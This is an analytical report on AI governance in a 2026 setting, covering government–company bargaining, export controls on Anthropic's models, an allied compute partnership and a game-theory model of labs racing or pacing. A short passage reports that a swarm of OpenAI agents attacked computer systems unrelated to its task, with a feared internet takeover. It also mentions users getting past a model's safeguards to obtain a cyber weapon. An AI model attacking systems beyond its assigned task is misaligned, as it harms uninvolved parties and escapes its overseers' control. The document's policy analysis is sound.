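A middle power negotiating with the United States has a fairly strong alternative to American models, because any country can download Chinese ones that are only a few months behind. Its alternative to American chips is weak, because Huawei's output is much smaller than Nvidia's and Chinese labs want most of it. The middle power should therefore be able to get good terms for using American models, but much worse terms for building its own data centres. Its bargaining position on models and chips would reverse if Chinese labs stopped publishing their weights while Huawei's production caught up.

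If a country threatens to turn to China, Washington may decide that it is an unreliable place for advanced chips. The threat also works best for the first few countries that make it, because each one that accepts an American deal weakens the others' position. The US would rather bargain with them separately. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* argues that a fragmented Europe is easier for Washington to manage, and that the lack of a common chip policy reduces Europe's bargaining power even though it has ASML.

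Other sceptics doubt that middle powers have enough resources to pool. Brookings concluded that they couldn't approach American spending on AI, which is a good argument against jointly building a rival to the frontier models. That limit matters less for a coalition that wants access or safety rules, since a country can withhold machines or access to its market without having its own frontier model. The more serious doubt is whether the states with the strongest leverage want to use it for the group or for themselves.

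### What the middle powers have signed

On 22 September 2026 the Dutch government published a call from leaders and ministers of 21 countries and the European Commission for control of frontier AI. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists Norway, Finland, Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, the Netherlands and Singapore among the countries. The leaders and ministers say companies should test models before release and let qualified outside experts assess them, and governments should coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also say members of the United Nations should consider a new body that would set standards, verify compliance and bring states together when AI passes agreed thresholds.

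The US, China, the UK, France, Japan and India didn't sign the call, so neither superpower joined in asking for a body to check on its developers. The signatories took on no obligations, because they called on others to act and asked governments only to "consider" the new institution.

The Paris Declaration of 9 November went further in one respect, because companies signed it alongside states. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine of each. The states are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the UK. The companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. The list does not include Google, SpaceX or any Chinese developer.

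| Who | Firmest commitments | What weakens them |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Disclose models' capabilities and known risks; be able to shut down models they control, including during training | Support for outside evaluation only "where appropriate" and consistent with existing practice |
| Governments | Offer whistleblowers secure channels | On liability for large-scale damage, they only "recognize the need" for clear laws |
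| All signatories | Publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format; comply strictly with national safety standards | No deadline; the standards may not exist |

The text sets no penalty and creates no inspection body, and the Dutch government classes it as a diplomatic statement. A company that broke its promise would face embarrassment and perhaps stricter laws. The shutdown commitment is still useful because it covers models in training and internal use, where outsiders would otherwise see little. But developers promise only to have a shutdown mechanism, not to use it when a foreign government asks.

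By rough 2025 figures, the nine states have about 14% of world GDP and 4% of world population, so they would miss both 20% thresholds. Some of them also belong to the American bloc. The table compares the June list of members in The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) with the three autumn texts.

| State | Pax Silica, June | September call | Paris, 9 November | San Francisco, 15 November |
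|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| China | No | No | No | No |
| UK, Japan | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| India | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Australia, Singapore | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Germany | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Netherlands, Norway, Finland | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Canada | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| France | Only through the EU | No | Yes | No |

According to Guancha, the *Financial Times* expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the Commission to sign the San Francisco text within days, which would make the overlap larger. Most middle powers thus want both American supply chains and limits on American developers. These aims are compatible as long as Washington doesn't mind the limits. If Washington made chip deliveries depend on dropping the demand for mandatory tests, the Netherlands would have ASML to bargain with, but Norway and Finland would have to rely on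 support from the rest of Europe.

The UK is in the best position to find out how much the US and China would agree to. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global AI agreement during the country's coming presidency of the G20, which includes both. Britain could start with incident reporting, which the September call and the Paris Declaration both support and which wouldn't require either superpower to slow down. It would be much harder to get them to agree to inspections of their data centres.

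## Governments with companies

Governments can promise one another to test AI models or slow their development, but companies would have to carry out most of these commitments. The commitments a government can offer other states therefore depend on its arrangements with its own companies, and on how easily the government or the companies can leave those arrangements.

### Seven kinds of arrangement

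The table lists the main arrangements, roughly in order of how much control the state has.

| Arrangement | What the state gets | What the company gets | How either can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase contract | Use of a model or service | Revenue and a prestigious customer | Cancel the contract or let it expire |
| Safety testing and early access | Warning of dangerous abilities before release | Expert testing and official goodwill | The company stops submitting models, or the state stops testing them |
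| Licensing | Power to delay or block a release | Clear permission to sell, with rivals under the same rules | The company gives up the market, or lawmakers repeal the rules |
| Public–private partnership | A say in a project and access to its results, for part of the cost | Money, land, power or protection | Withdraw under the contract, usually losing what it has put in |
| Equity stake | A share of profits, sometimes with votes or a veto | Capital | The state sells its shares, possibly back to the company |
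| Compulsion under emergency law | A particular action, immediately | Payment for what it supplies, or nothing | The state lifts the order, or the company wins in court |
| Nationalisation | Full control | Its owners may get compensation | The state sells the company; staff can resign |

The order is only rough, because the terms matter as much as the form. In August 2025 the US government took nearly 10% of the chipmaker Intel but no seat on its board. A Chinese state entity had earlier taken just 1% of a subsidiary of ByteDance, TikTok's owner, but got a board seat.

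Emergency powers can also be weaker than they sound. Belfield points out that the Defense Production Act, the main US law of this kind, mostly requires companies to fill government orders before others. Belfield considers nationalisation very unlikely, since the government would have to pay the market price or seize the companies against strong legal and political opposition. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that OpenAI was seeking funds at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, and that Anthropic's prospectus pointed to one above $2 trillion. Buying both at those prices would cost more than $3.4 trillion, and their researchers could still resign afterwards.

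### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

The US government and Anthropic fell out in February 2026 over a purchase contract. Anthropic wanted to bar the Pentagon from using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) reports that OpenAI signed its own contract for classified systems a day after the government acted against Anthropic. A second supplier gave the Pentagon the same advantage that the government had over two separate labs in the three-player bargaining example.

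Either side can normally leave a purchase contract, but the Pentagon went further and tried to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which would discourage other defence contractors from using its models. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls that attempt legally dubious. Anthropic was still fighting it in court when a larger dispute began in June.

### The June order and the export controls

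On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on early government access to AI models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It called for a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models qualified, using a classified test of their cyber abilities. The order says it doesn't authorise mandatory licensing.

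Ten days later the Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter to cut off all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff, from its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone.

Rozenshtein thinks the department probably used an "is informed" letter, which lets it impose a licence requirement on one company immediately and without public consultation. The department had used such letters to block chip sales to China, but nobody had enforced export controls on access to an AI model before. US rules treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. It is much less clear that an export occurs when a foreigner types questions to a model whose weights stay on an American server. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill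 to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests many members thought existing law didn't cover it. An essay in the Harvard Law Review also treats this use of the export rules as a stretch.

The two sides disagree about what happened before the letter. According to David Sacks, a former White House AI official who still advises Trump, a trusted partner of both sides showed that users could get around Fable's safeguards and obtain a working cyber weapon. Sacks says Anthropic then refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic describes a narrow flaw that exposed a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* mentions another explanation, that Anthropic had shared a powerful version of the model with a South Korean telecommunications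 company without White House permission.

The trusted partner was reportedly Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and one of its main suppliers of compute. If so, a company that profits from Anthropic's success supplied the evidence for shutting down Anthropic's best products. A scenario writer therefore shouldn't assume that a lab's investors and suppliers will side with it against the government, especially if they have large government contracts.

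The government first restored access to Mythos for "more than 100 American institutions", according to the blog post *The Once and Future Fable 5*. Public access to Fable returned on 1 July, 19 days after the letter, as part of an agreement. Bove (2026) calls the result a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

On 26 June, while the ban was still in force, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It said it was doing so at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". The administration reportedly approved a general release on 8 July, after a delay of about 12 days.

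### Whether this amounts to licensing

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in an article that these steps together created a licensing system that is voluntary "in name only". Adam Conner wrote both that article and the later Lawfare analysis, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), so they aren't independent support. But *What Should Be Done* (2026) comes from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank friendlier to the technology industry, and its author had predicted a de facto licensing system when Trump signed the order.

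Their description fits the summer of 2026 fairly well. Two leading developers needed the government's consent to sell their newest models, and one had lost access to its market after saying no. The system lacked most of what makes a licence useful to a company, such as published standards, a deadline for decisions and a way to appeal. It also lacked equal treatment, since the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities.

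In early August the administration showed its finished framework to leading AI companies but decided not to publish it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports some of the terms, citing people familiar with them. The framework appears to cover only closed models that are state-of-the-art and pose national security risks, and a source said that neither condition was clearly defined. Open-weight models seem to be exempt, including the Chinese ones that worry Washington most.

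The exemption could help smaller American developers catch up, because they would face fewer delays. But some of them fear that customers will prefer models the government appears to have approved. A 30-day wait would be a substantial burden, because it would use up almost a third of proprietary models' 93-day lead over open-weight ones. Developers may also have to limit their own employees' access to a model during the review. This could slow down work on the next model, because labs use their best models for research.

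Secrecy makes the arrangement easier to abuse. The Center for American Progress notes that a president could give early access to one political party, or hold back a company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. Secrecy also makes the arrangement less likely to last, since Congress can change the law and several senators have had to write to the administration to ask what the framework contains. Just Security argues that mandatory licensing would need the support of an existing or new law, so a court could also end the arrangement if a company were willing to sue.

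On 29 September the White House moved back towards self-regulation. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord that Trump described as "morally binding". It calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by boards, and allows for later laws. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Sacks treated it as the solution.

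### Coalition or coercion

The philosopher Robert Nozick argued in *Coercion* (1969) that an offer makes someone better off than they would otherwise have been, while a threat makes them worse off if they refuse. Applied to governments and companies, this distinction means the two are in a coalition if the company prefers the deal to refusing and having the government carry on as before. The government is coercing the company if the company agrees only because the government would punish it for refusing.

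Suppose a release is worth 100 to a lab, and the government asks for a delay that would reduce that value by 5. If the government offers testing and security advice worth 8 in return, the lab ends up with 103 and should agree. If the help is worth only 2, the lab ends up with 97 and should refuse. But suppose refusing might lead to a ban that would reduce the release's value by 20. The lab should then agree if it thinks the chance of a ban is above 15%. Seeing another company banned could easily raise its estimate from 2% to 30%, so the government may not need to punish a second company.

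| US episode | What refusing led to | Coalition or coercion |
|---|---|---|
| Testing by Anthropic and OpenAI since 2024 | No reported penalty | Coalition |
| Pentagon contract, February 2026 | The attempted "supply chain risk" label | Coercion, after bargaining failed |
| Letter of 12 June | A ban, after Anthropic had refused an earlier request | Coercion |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6 | OpenAI didn't refuse, but had just seen Anthropic's ban | Mostly coercion |
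| August framework | Unknown | Depends on the secret terms |
| September accord | No legal penalty | A coalition that asks little |

The testing agreements are the clearest example of such a coalition. The James Madison Institute notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have let the government test models before release since 2024, before the threats of 2026. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements in May. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, an official told Axios that before the June letter, the administration had asked Anthropic to pause the release "but was unsuccessful".

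A company can also want the government to compel it, as long as its rivals face the same rule. In the example, most of the lab's loss of 5 might come from customers leaving for a competitor during the delay. If every lab had to wait, the loss might be only 1, and advice worth 2 would leave the lab with 101. The lab would therefore refuse to wait alone but support a law that made every lab wait. Days before the June letter, Amodei had called for a government power to block dangerous models, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The letter included no such protection and applied to only one company.

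A government can coerce a company for years if the company cannot leave its jurisdiction. American labs could build more of their data centres abroad, but they would still be American companies, with most of their staff and investors under US law. However, coercion discourages candour. A lab that expects to lose its best product if it reports a flaw has a reason to report fewer flaws, and early warning is the government's main benefit from testing.

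### How far Chinese companies and the state act together

The Chinese government, Huawei and China's AI labs want different things, although players in Intelligence Rising treated China and its company almost as one actor. The government does have more ways to get what it wants. Since August 2023 it has required developers to pass a security assessment before they offer the public any generative AI that could influence public opinion. China had this formal licensing almost three years before the US government improvised its own version.

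Chinese companies also know they can be punished for defying the government. In November 2020 regulators stopped the payments company Ant Group's record share sale two days before trading was due to start, shortly after its founder, Jack Ma, had criticised them in public. A company that never disagrees with Beijing may share its aims or may fear similar treatment. Outsiders can't tell which until the government is distracted or weakened, so a scenario with a crisis in Beijing should test each possibility separately.

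China's government, its AI labs and Huawei disagree most over chips. Huawei wants to sell its chips to the labs, the labs want the best chips they can get, and the government wants both strong labs and independence from American suppliers. In August 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei chips, but that technical problems had delayed the model and forced DeepSeek to return to Nvidia chips for training. Beijing's limits on using Nvidia hardware at home and the US rule on renting chips abroad are now pushing Chinese labs towards Huawei, which can't make enough chips for everyone. Beijing can influence who gets them, so the labs will probably depend on it more.

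Their goals may differ too. DeepSeek says it is trying to build AGI, while the government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 focuses on spreading AI through industry and public services. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, a Chinese lab could be racing harder than its government wants. Beijing could also stop such a lab more easily than Washington could stop an American one, because China already has the licensing rules.

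Open weights suit both Chinese labs and the Chinese government for now. The labs gain users around the world, and the government gains influence in countries that can't get American models or don't trust them. That could change quickly if a Chinese lab built a model that was very good at breaking into networks, because anyone who downloaded it could use it against China.

### Interests that cross borders

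A company's interests are sometimes closer to those of foreign companies than to those of domestic ones. In December 2025, Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China if the US government received 25% of the revenue. These sales would bring money to Nvidia and the government, and better chips to Chinese labs. They would hurt Huawei, which would face more competition, and American labs, which would face stronger Chinese rivals. Anthropic has publicly supported tighter chip controls, which would also benefit Huawei by limiting competition from Nvidia.

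Beijing discouraged the purchases, which broke up a coalition that companies in both countries wanted. This is a good reason to put companies and governments in separate rows, even in a scenario about two national blocs.

American companies that build products on Chinese open-weight models now also have an interest in good relations between the two countries, or at least in avoiding a ban on the models. In a November 2026 report, the Republican chairs of two House committees called this use of Chinese models a security risk. China can't take back the copies that companies have already downloaded, but it has some influence over those that need each new version to stay competitive. American companies may be the main opponents of a ban, since they would have to pay for replacements.

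Some companies can act as brokers, shaping what each government believes about the other. A 2026 paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lu and colleagues, *When the chips are down*, describes technology actors as "power brokers" in the US–China AI race. Rendall and colleagues cite it when they argue that belief in such a race has taken hold in the United States. They also quote Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, who in August 2026 stressed the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

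Meta would gain from lighter regulation at home and weaker competitors abroad, so it would probably make much the same statements whether or not China was racing. Officials learn more when a company argues against its own interest. A chipmaker that warned against selling its chips to China would be more convincing than one that recommended the sales. But a company's interests can be hard to identify. A leading lab that asks for strict rules may be worried about safety, or it may expect the rules to hurt smaller competitors more than itself.

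The influence of a company that acts as a broker between two governments depends on both having few other sources of information. If the Super Intelligence Dialogue between Washington and Beijing became regular, officials could directly check companies' claims about the other side. If those talks collapsed, a company with customers or researchers in both countries could become much more important.

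### An allied public–private partnership

Belfield proposes a much closer arrangement, in which the US, its allies and leading Western companies would build frontier AI together. The states would include the UK, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada, Australia and some EU members. The companies could be Nvidia, TSMC, ASML and the large American AI developers. Belfield's model is the F-35 fighter programme, which has an American main contractor and several allied governments sharing the cost. Allies that contribute more get earlier deliveries and more of the programme's technology.

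The project would begin with a pilot in which the partners order the next generation of AI chips in advance, build a computing cluster and train one frontier model. If that went well, they would repeat it on a larger scale and then absorb the remaining private and national projects. Chipmakers might eventually sell their best chips only to the partnership. In the final stage, the partners would make agreements with adversaries.

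Belfield compares this with leaving frontier AI to private companies or to a single national project, and ranks the three on seven criteria. In the table, 1 is best.

| Criterion | Private companies | One nation | US-led allies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Free of racing pressure | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
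| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The allied project ranks first on five criteria and last on feasibility. Its low feasibility is a bigger problem than the table shows, because a project that never starts has no benefits. For example, if a successful allied project would be worth 10 and a successful national one 6, the allied project is the better choice only if it is more than 60% as likely to succeed as the national one.

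Belfield argues mainly that allies would share the expense, contribute resources the US lacks, and make the project safer. The argument about expense has weakened. In 2024, Belfield expected that a cluster and training run for hundreds of billions of dollars would mean "betting the company", but five US technology companies together may now spend that much in a single year. The argument about resources holds up better because these companies still need chipmaking machines from the Netherlands and chips from Taiwan, though they can buy both without sharing control.

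Allies could threaten to withhold those resources and start a project of their own. Belfield thinks a separate project would be a distant second-best for them, since Japan and South Korea rely on American protection, but that the threat might give them enough leverage to be included properly. The threat would be most credible before the US had built enough chip factories at home.

The argument about safety depends on how much say the allies would have. Belfield suggests that a rival would be less afraid of a surprise attack from a joint project, because persuading every partner in secret would be hard. But Belfield expects the US government to make the decisions and consult or merely notify its allies. The allies could complain or leave, but that might not help if Washington acted within hours.

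Partners could still reassure a rival by making secrets harder to keep. If eight partners each had an independent 10% chance of leaking a plan for an attack, the chance that at least one would leak it would be 57%. Having more partners would also make theft of the model weights more likely, so an arrangement that reassures Beijing would worry American security officials. Belfield proposes putting the clusters in the US, under American security as strict as at secret government sites. That could mean windowless rooms, intrusive background checks and restrictions on foreign staff, which Belfield acknowledges would slow research and make recruitment harder. Anthropic's foreign employees include some of the people who build its best models, so a strict nationality rule could damage the project it was meant to protect.

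Concentrated power is a more serious objection. Once the partnership had absorbed every other Western project and had priority for the best chips, no independent lab would be left to check its safety claims or offer researchers another job. Belfield argues that several democratic governments would be harder to corrupt than one, which is a fair point against a national project. But private companies at least compete with each other, while a president who controlled the partnership's main decisions would control the whole frontier. The partners could reduce this danger by stopping before the partnership absorbs all the other projects, or by giving some allies a real veto, though Washington would then have less reason to join. RCA, which also pooled rival companies' technology with official encouragement, later faced an antitrust case.

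The partnership would also exclude China. Belfield considers a joint US–Chinese project neither feasible nor desirable, mainly because of the risk of espionage, and hopes that a clear Western lead would leave time for safety work. But Rendall and colleagues warn that trying to get to AGI first could provoke a race and raise the risk of war. If China isn't yet racing, an alliance of its rivals that openly aims for an unbeatable lead might persuade it to start.

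Belfield thinks a state that couldn't win such a race would have to accept American dominance, negotiate or threaten to escalate. To make negotiation the most attractive option, the partners would have to offer China something early, such as a share of the benefits or the results of safety tests. But Belfield's plan leaves agreements with adversaries until the last stage, when the partnership would have the largest lead and the least need to make concessions.

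## Companies with companies

Belfield's partnership would need governments to organise it, but AI companies also deal directly with one another. They rent chips, invest in each other or merge. In September 2026, the heads of several leading developers began to support slowing down together, which is much harder to sustain than a commercial deal.

### Commercial ties

In a rental deal, each side benefits throughout the term. Anthropic, for example, uses SpaceX's chips while SpaceX collects rent. If either stopped delivering, the other would notice almost immediately and could sue. But the deal is vulnerable because SpaceX may find a better use for the chips. It has owned a rival developer, xAI, since February 2026, according to International Business Times UK, so it could use them to train xAI's Grok models.

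Suppose renting out the chips is worth 15 to SpaceX and training Grok on them would be worth 10. If a breakthrough at xAI raised the value of training Grok to 20, SpaceX would want its chips back. It would keep to the contract only if it would lose more than 5 by breaking it.

An investment only partly aligns two companies' interests. If a lab loses $100 million, an investor that owns 10% of it loses only $10 million. A government contract worth $15 million could therefore persuade the investor to act against the lab. This may help explain Amazon's reported part in the June dispute over Anthropic's models.

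A merger is harder to undo than a customer relationship or partnership. xAI can't take its chips and models and leave SpaceX, although its researchers can resign. But the merged parts can still have different interests, as Google's cloud business and DeepMind do. When Anthropic grows, SpaceX's chip rental business gains a bigger customer and xAI faces a stronger competitor.

An agreement to slow down AI development lacks most of what makes companies keep their other agreements with each other. Companies can free-ride on it or secretly break it in-house. If the agreement breaks antitrust law, no court will enforce it.

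Commercial ties could make it harder for companies to cheat on an agreement. A cloud company knows roughly how much compute a lab is using, and it could threaten to cut off a lab that broke the agreement. But the cloud company earns less if its customers train fewer models, so it may not want to report violations.

### A model of racing and pacing

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), the economists Fudenberg and Koh ask when two companies that care only about profit would slow down without a government making them. In their model, each company chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any time. Its capability is the sum of its past progress. A *safety threshold*, representing alignment research and society's preparedness, advances at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1.

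A disaster that would permanently end both companies' profits is possible only when the more capable company is above the threshold. The risk depends on how far above the threshold that company is, and it continues during a pause until safety catches up.

A company's profit grows with its own capability, at a rate α, and shrinks as its rival's capability grows, at a smaller rate β. For example, if α is 0.5 per year and β is 0.3 per year, a company that races alone for a year raises its own profit by about 65% and cuts its rival's by about 26%. If both race, both profits grow by about 22% a year.

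Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies. In the *racing* strategy, a company always develops at full speed. The *pacing* strategy depends on the company's position:

- A company that is behind races to catch up.
- A company that is ahead may race to a chosen distance above the threshold, then pause until safety or its rival catches up. If safety is too far behind, it races forever.
- Two companies that are level race while they are below the threshold and advance at speed g once they reach it. If they are slightly above it, they pause. If they are far above it, they race.

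To summarise the danger of racing, Fudenberg and Koh use an *effective hazard*, h. It is the constant risk of disaster that would make racing from the threshold worth the same as it is under the actual, possibly rising, risk. If two level companies start on the threshold and discount future profits at a rate r, the comparison has three steps:

1. If both pace, profits grow at g(α − β), and each company is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)) times its current yearly profit.
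2. If both race, profits grow at α − β, but the hazard acts like extra discounting. Each company is worth 1/(r + h − (α − β)).
3. Pacing pays at least as well as racing when h is at least (1 − g)(α − β).

The right-hand side of that condition is the growth the companies give up by pacing. If g is 0.5, the hazard must be at least 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 a year.

This threshold is very high. A hazard of 0.10 means a 39% chance of disaster within five years. Two companies that cared only about profit would still race at a hazard of 0.09, which means a 36% chance. Fudenberg and Koh point out that companies would pace more readily if they also counted the harm to everyone else.

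### Why racing can continue when pacing pays better

Two companies can both be better off slowing down together even if neither wants to slow down alone. If they are evenly matched and only one slows down, the other is still above the threshold, so the danger is unchanged and the slower company loses profit. A company with a lead can reduce the danger somewhat by slowing down, but only until its rival catches up and passes the threshold.

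Racing therefore remains an *equilibrium* (neither company gains by changing its strategy alone) until h exceeds (1 − g)α, which is 0.25 a year in the example. This produces three regions. The table assumes a constant hazard and a discount rate of 0.4.

| Hazard per year | Value if both race | Value if both pace | What is an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.0 | 3.3 | Racing; permanent pacing is impossible |
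| 0.15 | 2.9 | 3.3 | Both racing and pacing |
| 0.30 | 2.0 | 3.3 | Pacing, but not racing |

The middle region, from 0.10 to 0.25, resembles the Trust world of Roussel and colleagues. The outcome there can depend on what each company expects of the other. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's worked cases, a company with a small lead gets 0.3448 by racing at once and 0.3396 by slowing down until its rival catches up. Even this 1.5% difference is enough to keep the race going if the rival will race whatever happens.

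Public promises could therefore matter even without penalties, provided the companies are in the middle region. If Altman believes that Amodei will pace, Altman's best choice there is to pace too. Below 0.10, the same promise would have no effect, because each company could do better by breaking it, whatever the other did in response.

Starting early also matters. At a hazard of 0.15, two evenly matched companies already above the threshold would pause if safety needed about eight months or less to catch up. If it needed longer, they would keep racing, even though they would have paced if they had started at the threshold.

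Faster safety research makes pacing easier by reducing the growth that companies give up. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, one cutoff falls from 0.10 to 0.04 and the other from 0.25 to 0.10. A hazard of 0.15 would then rule out mutual racing. This result depends partly on assuming a constant hazard. If the hazard instead starts at zero and grows with distance from the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium no matter how fast safety research advances.

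### Hidden models

Fudenberg and Koh also consider the case where companies can't immediately see each other's progress, because a new model stays hidden inside a company for a fixed time before release. A company can then race in secret while its rival paces. By the time the rival finds out and races too, the company that cheated has a lead that it never has to give up. In the example, a year of secret racing produces a lead equal to six months of full-speed work.

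Using their formula with the same invented numbers gives the longest delay at which pacing can survive.

| Hazard per year | Longest delay before release |
|---|---|
| 0.11 | About 3 months |
| 0.15 | About 15 months |
| 0.20 | About 39 months |
| 0.25 or more | Any delay |

Secrecy is thus most damaging when the companies only slightly prefer pacing to racing. An outside evaluator who sees unreleased models can shorten the delay, and Fudenberg and Koh suggest that groups such as METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, could do this. A company can gain by letting evaluators in, because its rival then has less reason to race as a precaution.

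The calculation probably understates the value of a secret lead. In the model, a hidden system earns nothing and can't cause harm until it is released, and no company can exceed speed 1. A real lab can use an unreleased model to build the next one, so a secret lead might grow by itself.

### What the model leaves out

A third company could undo an agreement between two leading companies to slow development. On 3 December the best open-weight model was 93 days behind the leading proprietary ones. If the two leaders slowed to half speed while the open-weight model's developer worked at full speed, that developer would catch up in about six months, and the level of danger everyone faced would then depend on what it did.

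Parrack estimates that a shortage of compute makes a Chinese lab's research only about 53% as fast as a leading American lab's. At that speed, catching up would take more than eight years. The actual time is probably much shorter because followers can also copy published methods, but the estimate shows why chip controls may help American companies pace their development.

The model also leaves out governments and new entrants. A government could order one company to race or make all of them wait, and a high-profit industry that had slowed down would attract newcomers that had not promised to wait. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the US and China, but a state that fears military defeat has more than profit to lose by falling behind.

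Another simplification is that everyone knows where the safety threshold is. Two real labs could each sincerely believe they were pacing while one thought the other was far above the safe level. Safety is also assumed to advance at a fixed speed, so the companies can't use a slowdown to put more researchers on it, which is the main purpose of the actual proposals.

### What company leaders have proposed

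Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down in September. AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to its task, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet. The essay proposes three steps, which companies and governments needn't take strictly in order:

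- Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators the kind of continuous access that employees have.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others. If Fudenberg and Koh are right, this was a sensible place to start, because it addresses secrecy before anyone has to trust a promise. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of SpaceX supported the September call, which followed a letter from AI company employees. Their support may have made pacing seem more likely, but they gave up nothing by expressing it.

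Basu summed up the terms of the White House accord later that month as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. The law would also limit how fast AI could improve itself and, more generally, regulate the pace of frontier AI development. Amodei rejects a complete pause as neither feasible nor desirable, and wants the US to keep its export controls while it talks to China.

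The limit on self-improvement would make a developer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic already applies a 14-day wait to itself. If a new generation normally takes six months and no progress happens during the wait, a 14-day wait reduces the average speed of progress by 7%, and a 90-day wait reduces it by a third. If AI shortened each generation to one month, the 90-day wait would reduce speed by three-quarters. A fixed wait therefore becomes stricter as progress accelerates, which is useful if danger rises with speed but also makes cheating more tempting.

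Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made their own proposal on the same day. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they want labs to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A lab could pass each limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards. This proposal resembles the safety threshold in Fudenberg and Koh's model more than a waiting period does, because progress would depend on safety instead of elapsed time.

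### What to measure

A limit on capability needs a measure that rivals accept. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. More capable models usually have lower perplexity, so the limit could be the lowest perplexity allowed without further safeguards.

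Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. For instance, a lab could make a model worse at predicting the test text without making it worse at anything else.

Kaplan also warned that the measure would push labs towards reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. This can make a model much better at hacking or research without improving its predictions of text, so two labs could stay within the limit and still race.

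The exchange is more encouraging than general statements of support, because two competitors have started to argue about details and one has disclosed data. But they are still far from an agreement. A mix of secret tests, chosen and run by outside evaluators, would be harder to game than any single published number, though labs would have to trust the evaluators.

### The Dumfries House Principles

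Companies find it easier to agree on principles than on limits. In September, King Charles hosted AI leaders, including Hassabis and Nvidia's Jensen Huang, at Dumfries House in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, which runs discussions on international affairs, then held confidential talks with them to work out ten principles, which it published on 4 December.

*King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Dumfries House Principles describe caution at the frontier as common sense and call for AI that is safe, honest and transparent by design. Under the principles, humans must stay accountable where the stakes are highest, and people should share AI's benefits and burdens fairly. The principles aren't meant to prescribe a regulatory system, according to *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (Ditchley Foundation,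 2026).

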